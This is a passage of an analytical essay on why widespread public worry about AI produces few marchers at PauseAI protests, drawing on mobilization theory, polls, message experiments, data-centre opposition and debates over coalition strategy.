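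A person does not have to fear extinction to be a sympathiser, though. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with all kinds of concerns about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's article, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. Sympathisers can therefore include an illustrator who wants a pause because she fears for her income, but not a researcher who fears extinction and thinks a pause would be futile or harmful.

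Some protesters may be outside the mobilization potential. At the February march, one musician told Transformer that he wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came because of present-day harms ended up agreeing on a pause at the discussion afterwards. If so, some of them joined the mobilization potential only after marching.

Acceptance of demonstrations is harder to estimate. The table below shows how the ratio changes as the definition narrows, with an assumed turnout of 1,000. The last two rows are illustrations. One is for the case where half of those who favour a ban would accept marching for it. The other includes only those who went on any lawful demonstration in the past year, at the 6–7% rate found in the European surveys from 2002 to 2010. This is too strict, because many people approve of marches but haven't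 been on one recently.

| Who counts as a potential marcher | Adults in Britain | One marcher for every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried about AI's economic impact (70%) | 38 million | 38,000 |
| Favours a ban on smarter-than-human AI (60%) | 32 million | 32,000 |
| Favours a ban and accepts marching (half of the 60%) | 16 million | 16,000 |
| Favours a ban and demonstrated in the past year (6.5% of the 60%) | 2.1 million | 2,100 |

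Even under the strictest definition, the British ratio is less than a hundredth of the Dutch one, and the comparison favors PauseAI because the 74 Dutch opponents included people who disliked demonstrations. The London march would have done as well as the Dutch one only if PauseAI's mobilization potential in Britain had been no larger than about 18,500 people, or one adult in 2,900. YouGov's sample of 2,344 would probably have contained at most one such person.

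By contrast, at the Berlin coalition's rate of one in 1,900 to one in 3,900, a march of 1,000 people would need a mobilization potential of only about 2 to 4 million, or 4–7% of British adults. It may well be that no more than 7% both want a pause unprompted and would think of marching for it. In that case, the polls greatly overstate how much consensus mobilization has achieved, and PauseAI turns sympathisers into marchers about as well as a large coalition does. If the true share is closer to 30%, most of the loss comes later, among people who already agree. To tell these cases apart, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether they want a pause and whether they think a march is a proper way to press for it.

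## Which step fails: explanations for the gap between concern and protest

People who agree with the AI-safety movement may stay away from its protests for four reasons. Their agreement may be shallow, nobody may have asked them to come, they may doubt that protest works, or attending may be too burdensome. Several of these can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A movement needs better arguments if its supporters don't care enough, but it needs more people making phone calls if they never hear about its marches.

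### Shallow agreement

If agreement is shallow, people who tell a pollster they want a pause should rank AI low among their concerns, change their minds easily and refuse to help even when it would take very little effort.

AI's low ranking among public concerns is well established. In June, British adults ranked the cost of living and the NHS highest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

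An experiment bears on the other two predictions. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group read no message. Everyone else read a three-paragraph message by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI, in one of three randomly assigned versions. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the messages.

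In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The messages changed these shares as follows, in percentage points.

| Message | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces "mobilization potential", a term they use for willingness to sign, unlike Klandermans. But only the optimistic and balanced messages reduced it. The pessimistic message, which is the closest to what a protest group would say, persuaded more people that the government should act, while people's readiness to act themselves stayed about the same, give or take 2.5 points. In Klandermans's terms, it produced some consensus mobilization but no detectable action mobilization.

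The changes in opinion did not last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no differences in policy preferences between the groups, though a sample of that size might not reveal a small difference. Many people had little opinion to begin with. When asked to describe in their own words how AI and automation affect jobs, about 30% said they didn't know or gave an answer the researchers could not classify.

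The petitions also show how many people follow through when acting takes little effort. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign, but only around 3% did, or about 7 in 100 of those who had said yes. In the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles, 70 in 100 followed through. Every respondent in the experiment was invited to sign, and the petition was a click away, so neither a lack of contact nor the time involved explains much of the loss. Some people may have distrusted an outside link at the end of a long questionnaire. Others probably said they would sign because that was the easiest answer. The researchers could not match signatures to messages, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic message led to more signatures.

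These results apply only partly to catastrophic risk. The messages were about the economy and came from a politician, and the action was a petition rather than a march. Job losses also have familiar remedies, such as retraining and unemployment benefits, while extinction has no comparable remedy. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a warning that AI could kill everyone. The gap between wanting the government to act and being ready to act oneself is more likely to exist in both cases.

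### Jobs, children and extinction

Perhaps the movement is using the wrong argument. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

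The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone acted. Their own focus groups suggest why this difference matters. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The message test also only ranked the messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people each one persuaded. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public engaged with AI risk, and a third works for the communications agency Blue State. All three have a professional interest in the idea that better messages would mobilise people.

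They offer three psychological reasons why extinction fared poorly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They concede that they have no direct evidence for any of these in the case of AI.

A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. It had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation, many times the share in the three-country experiment. The trial supports the low rank of extinction but not the high rank of jobs, so the best alternative message may depend on the country or on how researchers ask.

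If extinction is the wrong argument, PauseAI's mobilization potential is smaller than it could be. But a third of even a small group of sympathisers would make a very large march. The least popular theme must still appeal to far more than one adult in 54,000, the share who came to Downing Street, so the choice of message cannot explain most of the gap.

### Too few invitations

If people really do agree with the movement but it has not reached most of them, turnout should grow with the movement's network rather than with public concern, and the protesters should resemble people the organisers already know.

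Turnout in London grew more than tenfold in a year and a half, while opinion moved much less. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white. The same article cites a survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, so a crowd drawn evenly from the worried public should have contained more women than men. This crowd looked more like the AI safety field, which has few women. That would be expected if people came because they knew somebody, although the description of the crowd is a reporter's impression of a single protest.

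The turnout is also consistent with few sympathisers having been invited. If PauseAI's invitations reached only about 18,500 sympathisers, plausible for a young organisation with few members, the London march drew the same share of them as the Dutch missile demonstration did of its own invited sympathisers. News coverage of AI does not replace such invitations. Millions of people learned about superintelligence from the warnings by company heads in September, but not about the rally at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November.

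Many of the people who most fear extinction from AI are outside the mobilization potential for a PauseAI march because they reject the means, though they agree with much of the cause. They are easy to contact through their own conferences, online forums and employers, much as Montgomery's bus boycotters were through their churches. But Transformer describes a field that long preferred research papers and private meetings with policymakers, partly because its members feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence.

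Researchers would have to follow people who received an invitation, as Van Laer did for the Belgian climate march, to find out how much of the gap comes from missing invitations. *To strike or not to strike* compares people who joined Swiss climate strikes with people who never had, and a similar survey on AI would show whether people stay away because they weren't invited or because they don't want to go. PauseAI could start by comparing its mailing list with a count of who came.

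### Doubt that protest works

A person can agree with the protesters, hear about the march in time and still think it pointless. John Sherman, who runs the campaign group GuardRail Now, told Transformer that the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference", not convincing them that superintelligence is bad. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the people they questioned saw AI as something that happens to them.

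PauseAI's main demand makes this worse. A marcher in London has to believe that pressure on the British government could help bring about a treaty binding American and Chinese companies, whereas the Dutch marchers only had to influence their own government. PauseAI could still motivate people with a nearer goal, such as a parliamentary debate.

If doubt is the main obstacle, a convincing account of how protest works should increase turnout. Evidence from climate campaigns is not very encouraging. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 ways of motivating people to act on climate change with 7,624 participants. Some were meant to make the issue feel relevant, some to make people think about the future, and some to convince them that their actions count. Appeals to social relevance worked best for getting people to share news articles. But people can share an article without much faith that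 it will have an effect, so doubt may matter more for a march. A survey is still needed that asks people who want a pause whether they think a demonstration would bring one closer.

### Practical and social costs

If the difficulty of marching keeps people away, easier actions should attract many more people, and they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, reports in *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* that its coalition had gathered over 25,000 petitions against a federal freeze on state AI laws. This is about 25 times the highest estimate for the London march, but several established organisations backed the petition, and it asked for much less than a pause.

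Travel and time cannot be the main explanation, though. Millions of Londoners could easily reach Downing Street, and other movements draw large crowds there. The main deterrent must be particular to AI protests, which suggests that it is social. Someone may not want to explain to colleagues why they spent Saturday protesting about human extinction, or may expect to feel out of place among programmers.

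Violence against AI leaders could make people less willing to protest. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Any damage from it did not stop the group from growing, as its London march in November was larger than the one in February.

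Practical obstacles therefore look like the weakest of the four explanations. Shallow agreement and a lack of invitations have the most evidence. They also reinforce each other, because a person with a mild opinion is unlikely to look for a protest and will come only if a friend asks. Doubt about protest is plausible but almost untested for AI.

### Why data centres are easier to oppose

Americans have organised in large numbers against one part of the AI industry, the data centres that AI runs on. Data Center Watch (2026) had counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states by the end of March 2026, up from 396 at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in those three months. The figures fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter (TechSpot, *AI data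 center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

These totals are a rough measure of opposition. Data Center Watch sells reports on the political risks of data centres, so it may benefit from high totals. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a "group" could have five members or five thousand. Even so, no campaign for a pause has approached this scale of opposition.

The obvious reason for local opposition to data centres is that the harm is near and visible. Residents worry about water, noise and electricity bills. A resident quoted by Fortune complained that when companies need new infrastructure, the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". Yet Fortune (2026) also cites a report that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so most opponents don't need one nearby to dislike the idea. The figure is weaker evidence about who takes action, because it covers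 everyone who opposes data centres, and local groups often fight ones that have not been built yet.

People who live near a proposed site are much easier to contact than people who want a pause in AI development, who aren't concentrated in one neighbourhood. An organiser can knock on every door near the site, and the people who answer may already know one another from school, church or work.

Residents can also win a local decision about a data centre. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists local governments that have suspended construction, including Santa Fe County, New Mexico, for 18 months, and Harpersville, Alabama, for six months, although Harpersville had not received a proposal. Seventeen ballot measures on data centres had advanced in the 2026 election cycle. A council meeting is a short drive away, and a hundred people there can reasonably think they might change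 a vote. Each of them is also less tempted to leave the effort to others than one person in a national campaign.

Data centre campaigns have the advantage at every later step, so the comparison cannot show which step matters most. A pause campaign could test this by fighting for a local decision, such as a city council resolution, and seeing whether turnout improves when the goal is winnable but the harm is still remote. It could not count on the 833 groups to join, because many of their members would presumably be satisfied if the developer built the data centre somewhere else, which would do nothing to slow AI.

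### A broad coalition or a single focus

Some organisers want to recruit these groups anyway. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy attributes all four problems to a small group of unaccountable executives and investors. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, argues that campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that issue.

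Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement at all. Leicht argues that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will end up dropping the issue of extinction, and that the demands that draw a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Such a movement could also waste AI safety's expert credibility and the vague public support for regulation. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* questions strategies that rely on AI becoming a major political issue, on the grounds that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI".

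McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and will listen to whichever groups have organised. Supporters of a single focus can point to ControlAI. Without needing a crowd, its three-person team used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

Klandermans's model suggests that a coalition is the better way to raise turnout, and the size of the Berlin coalition's march in September supports this. The model doesn't address Leicht's objection, which is about what the crowd would demand. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws against everyday harms, such as compulsory safety tests for chatbots, would later help to contain catastrophic ones, but they admit that politicians might stop at parental controls. A coalition could therefore draw a large crowd and win a law without affecting the development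 of superintelligence.

### Small protests now or a large one later

Organisers must also decide whether to keep holding small protests or wait until they could draw a large crowd. Two dozen people outside an office make a movement look weak. But a group that never protests has no stewards, contact list or experience when a large protest becomes possible. PauseAI could rally in Berlin within days of the September warnings because it already had people there.

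In field experiments during a German national election campaign, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) told politically interested people how many had joined major climate demonstrations. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* reports that this strengthened their belief that the movement could achieve things, especially among those who were more involved, but did not change their environmental attitudes or how they intended to vote. Large protests may therefore reduce doubts about whether protest works but do little to increase agreement with the cause. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that concern did rise after German protests, but the rise was about 1.4 percentage points smaller for each additional 10 points of prior concern. Worry about AI is already widespread,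 so protests probably have limited room to increase it.

It is less clear whether hearing about a large turnout makes people join the next protest. Hager, Hensel and Hermle gave supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning German movement high or low estimates of their own side's turnout. Higher estimates made the left-leaning supporters more willing to protest and the right-leaning supporters less willing. In another experiment, with 1,510 potential climate protesters in Germany's four largest cities, each additional percentage point of expected participation by others made a person 0.67 percentage points less likely to go. Klandermans's 1984 model allows for expected turnout to either raise or lower willingness to protest.

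The temptation to leave it to others should be weak at AI protests because the crowds are obviously too small. An organiser who can credibly promise a thousand people instead of fifty should gain from doing so. None of these experiments tested news of a protest by fifty people, and such news might well lower belief in the movement. Small protests are easier to defend as a way to recruit and train organisers than as a way to impress politicians.

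Organizers can use pledges to gauge turnout without gathering a small crowd in public. Supporters of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have been collecting pledges to march on Washington, and in 2026 a little over 1,000 people had signed up. If they kept their word as often as the Dutch petitioners did, about 700 would come, but travelling to Washington is much more demanding than signing a petition.
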